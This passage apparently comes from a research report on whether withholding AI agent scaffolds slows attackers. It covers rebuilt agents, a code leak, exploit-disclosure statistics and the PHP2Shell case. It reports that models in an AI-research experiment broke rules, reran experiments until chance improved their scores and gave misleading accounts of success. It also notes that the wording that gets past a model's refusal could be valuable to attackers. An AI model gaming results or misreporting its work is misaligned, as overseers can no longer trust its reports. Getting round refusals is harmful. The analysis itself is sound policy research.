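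Given only a prompt, the smallest model had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs. With the scanner as its scaffold, it never made that mistake, although it missed the real flaw in one of three runs. Fort also ran a cheap model over the entire FreeBSD kernel, which produced hundreds of possible flaws, and then used coding assistants to review the 30 or 40 most promising. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. The coding assistants may have been much stronger than the cheap model, so the cheap model's ability alone may not explain the result. Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and did not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

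clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* is an independent rerun of the scanner on the part of FreeBSD that contained the flaw, about 50 whole files. Its author, who teaches courses on this kind of work, used two open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card. Neither model reported the flaw in its first run. One invented a safety check that the code did not contain, and the other found the flaw but then voted to discard it as uncertain.

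In repeats of the stage that had failed, the first model found the flaw in all 17 scans of the relevant file, and the second kept it in 11 of 14 reviews. So a single failed run is poor evidence that a model cannot do something. This also weakens Semgrep's results a little, though eight runs per model are much better than one.

False alarms were harder to eliminate. Only one of the 30 findings from the first model's scan was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw the author was looking for. The author then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, which cut the list to five. In a separate test, the new stage kept the known FreeBSD flaw every time. A person still had to check the remaining findings.

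### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Most of these tests stop at finding a flaw, whereas an attacker also needs a working exploit. Fort asked small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their answers were plausible, but none included the method Mythos had used, and nobody tested them. Vidoc did not attempt an exploit. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack.

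Evidence from outside the company supports them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* separates finding flaws from exploiting them and calls the model a major advance in exploit development. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. A scaffold might narrow this gap, since Fort's small models had no tools to test their ideas. But no test in this dispute shows a small model building a working exploit for either flaw, so AISLE's claim that the system matters more than the model is well supported only for finding flaws.

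Even there, the evidence is much better for the FreeBSD flaw, which was fairly easy to recognise, than for the harder OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw using Vidoc's scaffold, but Opus is a large commercial model, and GPT-5.4 failed with the same scaffold. AISLE's critics are right that recognising a flaw in isolated code is much easier than finding it in a large program.

AISLE's case is strongest on the work around the model, such as dividing up files, repeating uncertain judgements and discarding false alarms. These steps made cheap models considerably more useful, so a team that withheld them would be withholding something valuable. They also cost little to develop and test. The stage added in the independent rerun was one more pass through the same model, and the whole project cost about $12, including failed runs.

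## How withheld scaffolds have been rebuilt

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described an agent called AlphaEvolve but kept its code private. About a week later a programmer released a free version that nearly matched AlphaEvolve's result on a geometry problem. The argument for withholding scaffolds depends on rebuilding being slow, and cases like this test whether it is. Most of these cases involve harmless systems that companies kept private for commercial reasons, so they are only a rough guide to hazardous agents.

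Outsiders can replace a withheld scaffold by rebuilding it from the published description, copying the original after a leak, or inventing an equivalent without having seen either. Rebuilding shows how much protection withholding still provides once a paper is out. Leaks are evidence of whether researchers can keep withheld material secret. Independent invention suggests what outsiders would have built if the researchers had published nothing.

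### AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by trial and error. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score new versions. A language model proposes a change, the scaffold runs and scores the result, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. Much of the design is in the orchestration code, which selects the earlier programs to include in the model's prompt. DeepMind published the general design and its results on a range of mathematical problems.

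One of those problems is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii have the largest possible sum. AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. On 20 May 2025 the programmer Asankhaya Sharma announced *OpenEvolve* (2025), an open-source version with the same main parts, and reported 2.634, 0.04% less. For this problem OpenEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which anyone could pay to use.

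OpenEvolve had some help from its author, Sharma. He divided the run into two phases, and for the second he changed several settings and rewrote the prompt to suggest optimisation techniques. OpenEvolve's first program placed the circles in rings and scored about 1.87. By the hundredth round it had switched to a grid and reached about 2.32. The breakthrough came when it began using a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts the positions and sizes of all the circles together to increase the total. *OpenEvolve* describes the two-phase strategy as crucial for getting past plateaus.

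Sharma saw that the search had stalled and told the model what kind of solution to try. Another programmer, who rebuilt AlphaEvolve that summer as a learning exercise, did not accept this as a full replication, and then scored slightly higher than the original with a fairly simple program. Sharma's hint took little work, but it is the kind of detail that is missing from a paper when the prompt is withheld, so he had to supply it himself, which he did within days.

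Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) write in *GigaEvo* that AlphaEvolve's published description leaves out many details, making it harder to reproduce. They still built a working system, which scored 2.636 on the 26-circle packing problem, slightly more than AlphaEvolve. They also tested it on placing 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. It scored 0.0364 against AlphaEvolve's 0.0365, with what looked like the same arrangement.

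Khrulkov and colleagues made their own choices where the description lacked detail or did not suit them. AlphaEvolve normally has its model write only the lines of code that change. Many open-weight models got that format wrong, so GigaEvo can have the model rewrite the whole program instead. The team also did not use the separate populations of programs that OpenEvolve maintains, because early tests showed no apparent benefit.

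GigaEvo's scores are imperfect evidence about the scaffold for two reasons. The team experimented extensively with circle packing while developing the system, so it may be better tuned to that problem than to others. GigaEvo also ran on an open-weight Qwen3 model released after AlphaEvolve, and a better model can make up for a worse scaffold. GigaEvo was published six months after AlphaEvolve, but that gap is weak evidence of how long the work took.

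### Why a matching score can mislead

Someone built OpenEvolve from a published description and, using models of roughly the same generation, almost matched the original on the same task within about a week. This is close to the most direct refutation of the premise that rebuilding is slow. The main doubt is whether one score on one problem establishes parity.

DeepMind had published the score to aim for, so anyone rebuilding the system knew how much they still had to improve. On other problems, they often had nothing to compare with. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open version of AlphaEvolve, uses DeepMind's reported numbers because AlphaEvolve's code is closed, but tests OpenEvolve directly under matched conditions. *CreativeBench* (2026) uses OpenEvolve, mostly at its default settings, as a stand-in for AlphaEvolve. A low score for OpenEvolve could then come from the default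 settings, the choice of model or a real gap between OpenEvolve and AlphaEvolve, and nobody can tell which without the original.

Circle packing may also be too easy a test. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni et al., 2026) found that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. If so, outsiders could do without AlphaEvolve's missing details because those details added little. That would be evidence against the premise that the scaffold adds much, and it would not show how long it takes to rebuild a scaffold that does.

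*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of four open systems, including OpenEvolve, on 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks were programming-contest problems, which have a public score that the agent can see and a private test that it cannot. Two of the four systems did worse on the private test, despite better public scores, on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private test while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610. A rebuilt scaffold can therefore score as well as its rivals on a published benchmark and do much worse on something new.

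Pelleriti and colleagues also classified the changes that the agents made to their programs. The agents most often adjusted numbers, but the score was most likely to rise when they brought in an outside software library, made the program faster or redesigned it. This fits Sharma's experience with the optimiser, although the labels for outside libraries agreed poorly with a human checker's. Someone rebuilding such a scaffold may gain more from one good suggestion in the prompt than from copying every detail of the orchestration code.

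OpenEvolve and GigaEvo are good evidence that competent programmers can rebuild a system's general design in days or weeks, but weaker evidence that the result is as capable as the original. Pelleriti and colleagues list at least seven open frameworks of this type, so a newcomer in 2026 would not have to rebuild anything.

### An open version of Deep Research in 24 hours

In early February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web at length and writes a report. It withheld both the scaffold and the underlying model, o3. Outsiders could see what the product did and knew its score on GAIA, the set of questions that Starace later used to compare scaffolds.

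Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and software, announced an open version of Deep Research that its team had built in 24 hours. It could browse the web, search within pages, handle files and do calculations. Hugging Face reported that the open version, using an older OpenAI model called o1, correctly answered 55% of the validation questions in the GAIA benchmark, compared with 67% for Deep Research.

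The open version scored 12 points lower, a gap that could come from the model, the scaffold or both. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Open Deep Research* (2025), an online discussion, the crucial part that the imitations lacked was the o3 model. But in Starace's tests of newer models, changing only the scaffold moved scores on the harder GAIA questions by 6 to 28 points.

A scaffold alone may not have been able to supply all of the missing ability. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, later released an open research agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, which McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes as a model. When a company trains a model for a particular job, the model's weights come to hold some of what would otherwise be in the prompt or orchestration code, and an outsider with a perfect copy of the scaffold would still lack it.

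Readers of papers on hazardous agents are usually better placed to rebuild them than Hugging Face was, because they can use the same model. Fang and colleagues and the Coscientist team both used GPT-4 rather than training a special model. Hugging Face's 12-point gap therefore probably overstates how far a rebuilt version of either agent would fall short of the original.

Newer models in simple scaffolds can also outperform older agents whose scaffolds were withheld. In Starace's tests, GPT-5.5 in a plain ReAct loop answered 76% of the harder GAIA questions correctly. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67%, but on a slightly different set of questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone who could not copy OpenAI's agent in 2025 could get similar performance a year later by running a better model in a simple loop.

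### The Claude Code leak

The source code of Anthropic's Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, leaked on 31 March 2026. Within hours, people had copied it to other sites and produced rewritten versions.

Those rewrites were fast because their developers had the original code. They could read every prompt, see how each tool worked and check their version against the source. A reader of a paper that omits the code has to guess at much of this and test the guesses by experiment. The speed of the rewrites is therefore almost no evidence of how long it would take to rebuild the code from a description.

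The case shows that secrecy is fragile, because no company can recall code that strangers have copied to many places. Copies reached researchers such as Barbaste and colleagues.

A product's scaffold may be more likely to leak than a research prototype's. Anthropic distributes Claude Code to customers and updates it often, and any release could expose the scaffold by mistake. A university team may never send its prompts to anyone. But such a team probably has weaker security than a large AI company, and a small scaffold is easy to pass on. Fang and colleagues' whole prompt would fit in one email. One leak is too little evidence to estimate how often research scaffolds leak.

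The leak also may not have made anyone's agent much better, since Claude Code had not done significantly better than a simple ReAct loop in METR's tests. A leaked prompt tuned to find software flaws could be far shorter and more useful to an attacker.

### How well AI turns papers into code

People who want to rebuild a withheld scaffold can now ask an AI model to write it. In *From Articles to Code*, Movassaghi, Momenzadeh and Meyer (2025) tested this by giving several models the text of papers describing five data analysis methods and asking for a working program for each. OpenAI's o4-mini-high eventually produced all five programs, though it needed help with two of them.

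Two of the methods were old and widely used, and the programs worked about as well as the standard software. The researchers instructed the models to disregard their training on each method, but an instruction cannot remove that training, so the results for the less common methods better indicate what someone could do with an unfamiliar paper.

One of these was Augusta, a method from 2024 that uses measurements taken over time to infer which genes influence one another. The model's program ran and found the same links between genes as the original software, but its classification of links as positive or negative matched the original's only about half the time. Repeated attempts gave essentially the same result. After the researchers showed it the original code, the model found three choices that the paper had not specified: how to group the measurements, how to estimate a statistic, and what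 to do when two genes peaked at the same time. Its program then matched the original perfectly.

o4-mini-high failed to rebuild another method, which removes errors from laboratory measurements, until the researchers explained the layout of the example spreadsheet. Google's Gemini failed when given only the paper. When given a link to the original code, it produced a program that ran but removed little of the error. It failed again when given the full text of the code. Even a complete copy of the code may therefore be of limited use to someone whose model cannot handle it.

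In the last case, the paper contained almost no detail about the method, so the model found the older publication that did on the web and worked from that. Its program picked out the same top 15 results as the standard software. Leaving a detail out of one paper does little good if an earlier paper contains it, and many components of hazardous agents, such as the ReAct loop, come from earlier papers.

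Movassaghi and colleagues wanted programs that behaved exactly like the originals. Rebuilding an agent is easier in one respect, because any version that works will do. A programmer testing a hacking agent on a private copy of some software can see whether it got in and change the prompt if it did not. The Augusta program, by contrast, ran without errors and produced plausible results, so the researchers discovered the mistake only by comparing the program with the original. A chemistry agent with a badly rebuilt tool could fail in the same way, by giving a confident answer that nobody can check without a laboratory.

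PaperBench, a test made by OpenAI, is harder. According to Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and tests, agents must replicate recent papers from a leading AI conference by writing all the code for the experiments themselves, using the text and none of the original code. OpenAI supplements each paper with a list of clarifications, which suggests that the papers alone left gaps. Someone working from a paper on a hazardous agent would have no such list unless the paper's authors chose to answer questions.

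Models became considerably better at large programming jobs in 2026. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reported that AI could reimplement entire programs without access to the source code. A scaffold is mostly ordinary code, so the programming is now a much smaller obstacle to rebuilding one than it was when Boiko and colleagues withheld theirs in 2023.

AI agents are still weak at judging what to try next. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, concluded that agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other essential parts of it. The agents had trouble backing out of dead ends, used their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. A second model in a different scaffold had the same problems. These faults would matter more to someone who left an AI to rebuild and tune a scaffold on its own than to someone who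 checked its progress and suggested a new approach when it got stuck, as Sharma did with OpenEvolve.

### Inventing the missing part independently

Someone who has not seen a scaffold or a description of it may still build a similar one. Two teams published similar chemistry agents, Coscientist and ChemCrow, in the same month, so neither team is likely to have worked from the other's paper. GPT-4 had just become available, and the idea of letting a language model use tools was already public. If either team had withheld its paper, the other would still have shown what such an agent could do.

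Independent invention is much harder when the missing part is a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent advance they had never seen. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 hours of GPU time, and no internet access.

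Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for time and excluded improvements that broke the rules, and even that 15% seems to have come from earlier methods the model already knew. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success.

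Knowing about SDPO did not enable any model to match the original result. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had difficulty implementing a known idea as well as finding a new one.

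Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI systems, ran a related test in August 2026. Agents without internet access had to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps and were told that a better one existed. The latest human claim was 2,600 steps. The best models did far better than the rest, but being told that an improvement was possible was not enough for them to invent a fundamentally new method. A paper that omits the details of its method gives readers the same kind of hint.

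These results support withholding a new idea more than withholding a scaffold. The agents had to discover a training method, and each experiment used a good deal of expensive computing time. Rewriting a prompt, by contrast, takes minutes, and a paper on a hazardous agent normally explains the idea behind it. Epoch AI also tested only one advance with a handful of models, and the newest models did better than their predecessors. Even so, the experiment is evidence against the claim that AI can quickly supply whatever a paper omits.

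### What carries over to hazardous agents

Almost all of the programming in an ordinary agent can be reused in a harmful one. The loop that lets a model run commands is the same whether the model repairs software or attacks it, and a tool wrapper for a web browser works the same way whatever the user wants to find. Many of these components are already public, as Boiko and colleagues acknowledged when they pointed readers to existing agent frameworks.

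OpenEvolve and the open Deep Research were popular projects, whose makers could publish half-finished code and ask for help. Someone rebuilding an agent for a crime would instead have to avoid attention and might work alone, though they could still download what others had shared for legitimate reasons. They would also have to get a model to carry out their requests. A commercial model may refuse, or its provider may close the account, and the wording that avoids a refusal could be the most valuable part of a withheld prompt. With an open-weight model there is no account to lose, but the model may be less capable, as the ones Fang and colleagues tried in 2024 were.

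Two cases described earlier come closer to rebuilding a hazardous scaffold. Yu and colleagues modelled a chemistry agent on ChemCrow, and Vidoc Security searched for flaws that Anthropic had announced. But Yu and colleagues published well over a year after ChemCrow and built their own, larger set of tools, and Vidoc knew which files contained the flaws. The best test of the premise for hazardous agents would be a timed attempt to rebuild a withheld scaffold from its description alone, and neither case was such an attempt.

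### What makes a scaffold quick or slow to rebuild

Quick, easy testing seems to matter most in rebuilding a withheld scaffold. A computer can score a circle packing immediately, so someone rebuilding the system can test many ideas in a day. Hacking agents are nearly as easy to test when the target is software that anyone can install privately. Feedback is much slower if every trial needs a chemical reaction, or if a failed attempt against a real company might alert its staff.

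A scaffold is also easier to rebuild if it is a new arrangement of familiar parts. AlphaEvolve combined a language model with evolutionary search, which programmers had used for decades. Rebuilding is faster still when a paper reports which parts improve performance, as Zhu and colleagues' did.

A scaffold takes longer to rebuild when its performance depends on a lot of tuning that the paper does not describe. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks on elicitation for its hacking tasks, although it already had a good scaffold and an experienced team. An outsider could have a basic version running on the first day and still need weeks to match the final one, but they may not need to match it if the basic version is good enough for the target.

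The slowest parts to replace are those that are not text or code, such as private data, a specially trained model or access to a laboratory. Coscientist's planning loop would now be a modest programming project, but its coupling reactions also required a liquid-handling robot and the right chemicals. Fang and colleagues' 91-line agent needed none of these resources and is probably among the quickest withheld scaffolds to rebuild.

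## Which attackers are slowed, and for how long

Withholding a scaffold is unlikely to stop skilled programmers for long. Some produced working versions of AlphaEvolve and Deep Research within about a week. The third premise concerns people who would use a published agent to cause harm but could not build one themselves. The best evidence about them comes from computer security, where researchers have published attack tools for decades and recorded many of the attacks that followed.

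### Four groups with different skills

Withholding a prompt delays a government intelligence agency by a few days, or some weeks if the original needed a lot of tuning. The agency employs people who write attack software, and they can build their own agent, test it on private copies of a target's software and adapt it when it fails. The agency may not want a published version anyway, since defenders will have studied it and may recognise the traces it leaves.

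Skilled criminals can also program, but they have to make a profit, so they have good reason to use a free scaffold that saves them labour. Without one, they can write a rough version, buy one from another criminal or keep using their existing methods.

Unskilled users can install a program and follow instructions, but they can't tell why the program failed. AI coding assistants have narrowed the gap between them and programmers, because a model can now write the agent loop and the tool wrappers on request. Unskilled users have a harder time judging whether an agent that runs on a test machine will also work against a real company.

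Some people would try a hazardous agent out of curiosity if one were available. Most of them mean no harm, though they could cause some by accident, and many would give up if the agent took more than an afternoon to set up. Withholding scaffolding and prompts probably stops a larger share of this group than of any other, but prevents the least harm here.

In 2020 Paul Litvak, of the security company Intezer, searched malware samples and published reports of attacks for signs of 129 free public hacking tools. He found that both ordinary criminals and state-backed groups used these tools, but that attackers rarely adopted the ones that took a deeper understanding to use, even when they were clearly powerful. Litvak could only count attacks that someone had noticed, and familiar tools are easier to notice, so his survey may overstate how much attackers rely on them. It still suggests that a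 modest amount of extra work deters some attackers.

### Attacks after researchers publish exploit code

Researchers often publish exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, to prove that the flaw is real. Published exploits are the closest older counterpart to published scaffolds, but the comparison is imperfect. An exploit works on a single flaw and becomes less useful as people install the fix, while a scaffold can be used against many targets.

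Attackers ignore most software flaws. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found recorded attacks on only 3.7% of the flaws in its data, which ran from June 2016 to June 2018. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes published exploit code and attacks as "only loosely linked", because attackers never use much of the published code and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

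Publicity seems to attract attackers. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* summarises older research which found that disclosing a flaw makes attacks start sooner and, in the short run, happen more often. Part of that research compared full disclosure with disclosure to a limited circle, which is much like the choice between publishing a scaffold and withholding it. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets.

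*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reviews work by Bilge and Dumitras on what happened when secret flaws became public. In records from 11 million computers, they found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The first attackers already had working exploits, so much of the increase presumably came from people who had lacked the exploit or hadn't known the flaw existed. This is good evidence that some attackers fall in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", at least for software flaws.

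The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, worked with the security company Kenna to measure how the timing of exploit code's release affects attacks. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. It found that when exploit code came out before the fix, attacks began 47 days earlier and attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of the 15 months studied, instead of 9. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which used flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and repair records from nearly 500 organisations, found that attacks began 98 days earlier. It also found that companies took about 10 days longer to repair flaws when exploit code was released early, contrary to the argument that early release pushes them to repair flaws faster.

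### Why the effect of publication is hard to isolate

The shift was 47 days in one volume and 98 in the next, so the answer depends heavily on the sample. A more basic problem is that flaws with published exploits differ from other flaws. Researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that are easy to use and do serious damage, and attackers prefer the same flaws. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found public exploit code for 43.8% of flaws that let an attacker insert commands into a program, but for only 10.3% of flaws that let a program read memory it should not. Attackers might well have concentrated on command-insertion flaws even if nobody had published exploit code.

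Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before anyone publishes exploit code for it. Of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers had used 97 before a fix existed, according to figures cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws with both known attacks and public exploit code, and found that the code typically appeared 12 days after disclosure. So for many such flaws, researchers were probably writing exploits after attacks had begun.

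Published exploit code also helps defenders detect attacks. A security company can program its sensors to recognise a known exploit, so it may record attacks it would otherwise have missed. Some of the apparent increase in attacks could therefore be an increase in detection. A proper test would require researchers to publish exploits for randomly chosen flaws, which nobody is likely to try.

None of these problems makes the effect disappear, because differences between flaws can't easily explain a sudden jump in attacks on the same flaw just after disclosure. But that jump followed news of the flaw, and nobody has measured how much smaller it would have been if the news had come without working code. Researchers who announce what their agent can do but withhold its scaffold are also releasing news without working code, so it is similarly unclear how much this slows attackers.

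### How attackers have obtained AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. They had divided the attacks into smaller tasks and automated 80 to 90% of the operation, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also notes. Withholding a researcher's scaffold would have made little difference to them, because they wrote their own orchestration code around a commercial coding product and connected it mostly to ordinary public security tools.

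HexStrike AI is a free, ready-made scaffold that connects language models to more than 150 security tools. Its developer offered it to people who test systems with permission, but in September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix networking products. Forum posts are weak evidence, since criminals exaggerate and Check Point had not tied the tool to confirmed break-ins. If the posts were sincere, their writers were the kind of people the third premise describes.

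The same case also weakens the second premise, that the scaffold is not available elsewhere. Anyone who can download HexStrike AI has less need of a scaffold that a university team withheld. Whenever criminals adopt a public framework, their adoption supports the first premise by showing that such people exist, but it also shows that they already have something to use, so a withheld scaffold matters to them only if it does something the free ones do not.

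State-linked attackers seem to have kept building their own scaffolding. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes an operation that combined AI with custom malware. Such reports come from companies that sell AI models or protection against attacks, and they cover attackers who got caught. Unskilled attackers whose agents failed may never appear in a report, so the published cases are better evidence about successful attackers than about everyone who tried.

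### Exploits made from the fix alone

When a software company fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old version with the new one, find what changed and work out what was wrong. This used to take experts a long time. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models had shortened the job. An "N-day" is a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere, like the "one-day" flaws that Fang and colleagues studied. For each of 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages, they gave each model the changed code and both versions of the software, but none of the private reports about the flaws. An exploit counted as a success if it read a secret file on the old version and failed on the repaired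 one.

Claude Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other two models none. On 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is secret, Mythos Preview took full control of the test machine in eight cases, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per success. None of the other models took full control.

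The Windows tests used a deliberately plain scaffold, which gave the model a command line, a text editor, standard analysis programs and a few scripts for running its code on the test machine. An attacker with the same model would not have needed anyone's secret prompt, which is strong evidence that a special scaffold is not always necessary. The evidence is weaker for less capable models. Opus 4.8 came close to a full Windows exploit several times but could not combine the parts. A more elaborate scaffold might have been enough, but Xiao and colleagues did not try the model in one.

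The experiment does not quite establish Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that one person can now turn a month of fixes into exploits in an afternoon "with no specialized expertise". Specialists chose the flaws, prepared the files and built the test machines, and no novice took part. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine by itself, while an attacker would also have to get through the rest of the browser. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that customers face. Still, the best model wrote exploits at low cost, and that was the step that most depended on scarce experts.

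A case from July 2026 shows how quickly people outside a laboratory can work out withheld details. Searchlight Cyber had found a flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. When the fix came out on 17 July, it withheld the technical details to give site owners time to update. The first attack attempts came about 90 minutes after the fix, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Within hours, other researchers had compared the versions and begun publishing exploit code, and by 19 July there were reports of mass attacks. Withholding the details gave site owners almost no extra time, because skilled readers could work out the flaw from the fix and some of them shared their exploit code.

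### PHP2Shell

Three months later, a similar secret was kept much better. During an audit under an OpenAI programme, the security firm Calif found two old flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. The flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, could together let a stranger run commands on a web server. PHP's maintainers spent weeks preparing a fix and shared it privately with close to 100 companies, so that the largest hosts could protect their customers before the public release on 21 October 2026.

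On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told the software company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his company found the flaw itself that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. Barnes (2026) describes this account and the dispute that followed in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Lorenc had a motive to stress how easy the flaw was to find, since he used this to justify releasing fixed software more than six hours before the agreed time. If he is right, a hint that named only the software, which Bostrom would call an attention hazard, was enough for a skilled team to find the flaw.

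Others may have had the secret too. Amazon runs decoy servers that record attacks, and one of them logged an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the release. Several more attempts, apparently by different people, followed in the early hours of 21 October, after news of the coming fix had leaked and the maintainers had moved the release forward by a day. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it did not know how the first attacker had obtained the information, or whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system. Lorenc said that other companies had confirmed real attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had reported a success.

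Many people expected a wave of break-ins once the fix was public, but it did not come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the secrecy, which largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, which probably defeated most attackers. An exploit had to suit its particular target. Screenshots of supposed exploits circulated on social media, but Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation's security team told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that several worked only on a specially altered test system. Those would have been useless to someone who could only download exploits. At the end of October, the security company Wiz still had not found a complete public exploit that worked on any target, though some of its partners had good private ones.

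A suspected Chinese attacker seems to have developed its own exploit for a type of firewall, a device that guards the edge of a network, instead of waiting for a public one. Investigators at the security company Dream found the exploit, along with signs of Claude Code and two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 that the exploit suited. On 23 and 24 October, the attacker broke into 24 firewalls and then concentrated on servers linked to the US government.

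Ordinary websites fared much better. Another security company, GreyNoise, had counted only about six successful attacks by 29 October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that by 30 October nobody had broken into a WordPress site through PHP2Shell, even though more than 22 million exposed systems were potentially affected.

The PHP2Shell episode shows more clearly than any of the statistical studies how much an attacker's skill affects the delay. A strong defensive team needed one night and a hint. A well-prepared attacker had a custom exploit working within three days of the release, and may have started earlier. Less skilled attackers had achieved almost nothing after nine days, even though the fix was public. A published exploit that worked everywhere would probably have helped them, as the WordPress case suggests. PHP2Shell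 is only one case, though, and the flaw was unusually difficult, so withholding an ordinary prompt or tool wrapper would delay the same people for less time.

### Estimating the delay

Withholding a scaffold delays attackers who can only download one, rather than build it, until someone publishes a working rebuild, the original leaks, or a newer model does the job in a scaffold that is already public, whichever happens first.

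When several groups try to rebuild a withheld scaffold, the delay that matters is the time the fastest group takes. Suppose that 20 groups work independently, and that their rebuilding times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100 days. This means that a group still at work has the same chance of finishing on any given day, however long it has been trying. The probability that one group is still unfinished after *t* days is e^(−*t*/100), so the probability that all 20 are unfinished is that number raised to the 20th power, e^(−20*t*/100), or e^(−*t*/5). The time until the first rebuild therefore also follows an exponential distribution, but its average is 5 days, compared with the 100-day average for a single group.

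In computer security, the time before an exploit appears is skewed in the same way. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Householder and colleagues studied 3,164 flaws with public exploit code. Half of the exploits appeared within 2 days, but a few took so long that the average was 91 days. An author who expected readers to need the average time would overestimate in most cases.

The 5-day estimate depends on assumptions that may not hold. Under an exponential distribution, a group could finish on the first day. If every group instead needs at least 30 days, followed by an exponential wait that averages 70 days, the average is still 100 days but the first rebuild comes after about 33. The groups may also all be waiting for the same resource, such as private data or a laboratory robot, in which case the fastest will not be much quicker than the rest. And a rebuild helps other people only if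 its makers share it. If only 2 of the 20 groups would publish, the expected wait for a public version rises from 5 days to 50.

Attackers without a special scaffold must wait for a newer model to match it, and the wait depends on how much the scaffold adds. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, if the scaffold lets a model complete tasks twice as long, newer models in a plain scaffold would catch up after 4.7 months. If the tasks are only one and a half times as long, the wait would be less than 3 months. Two models released in April 2026 beat the trend by a wide margin, so the wait may be shorter than these figures.

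An attacker without the better scaffold can also spend more on tokens instead of waiting. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex retried the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Part of that gain may come simply from the second try.

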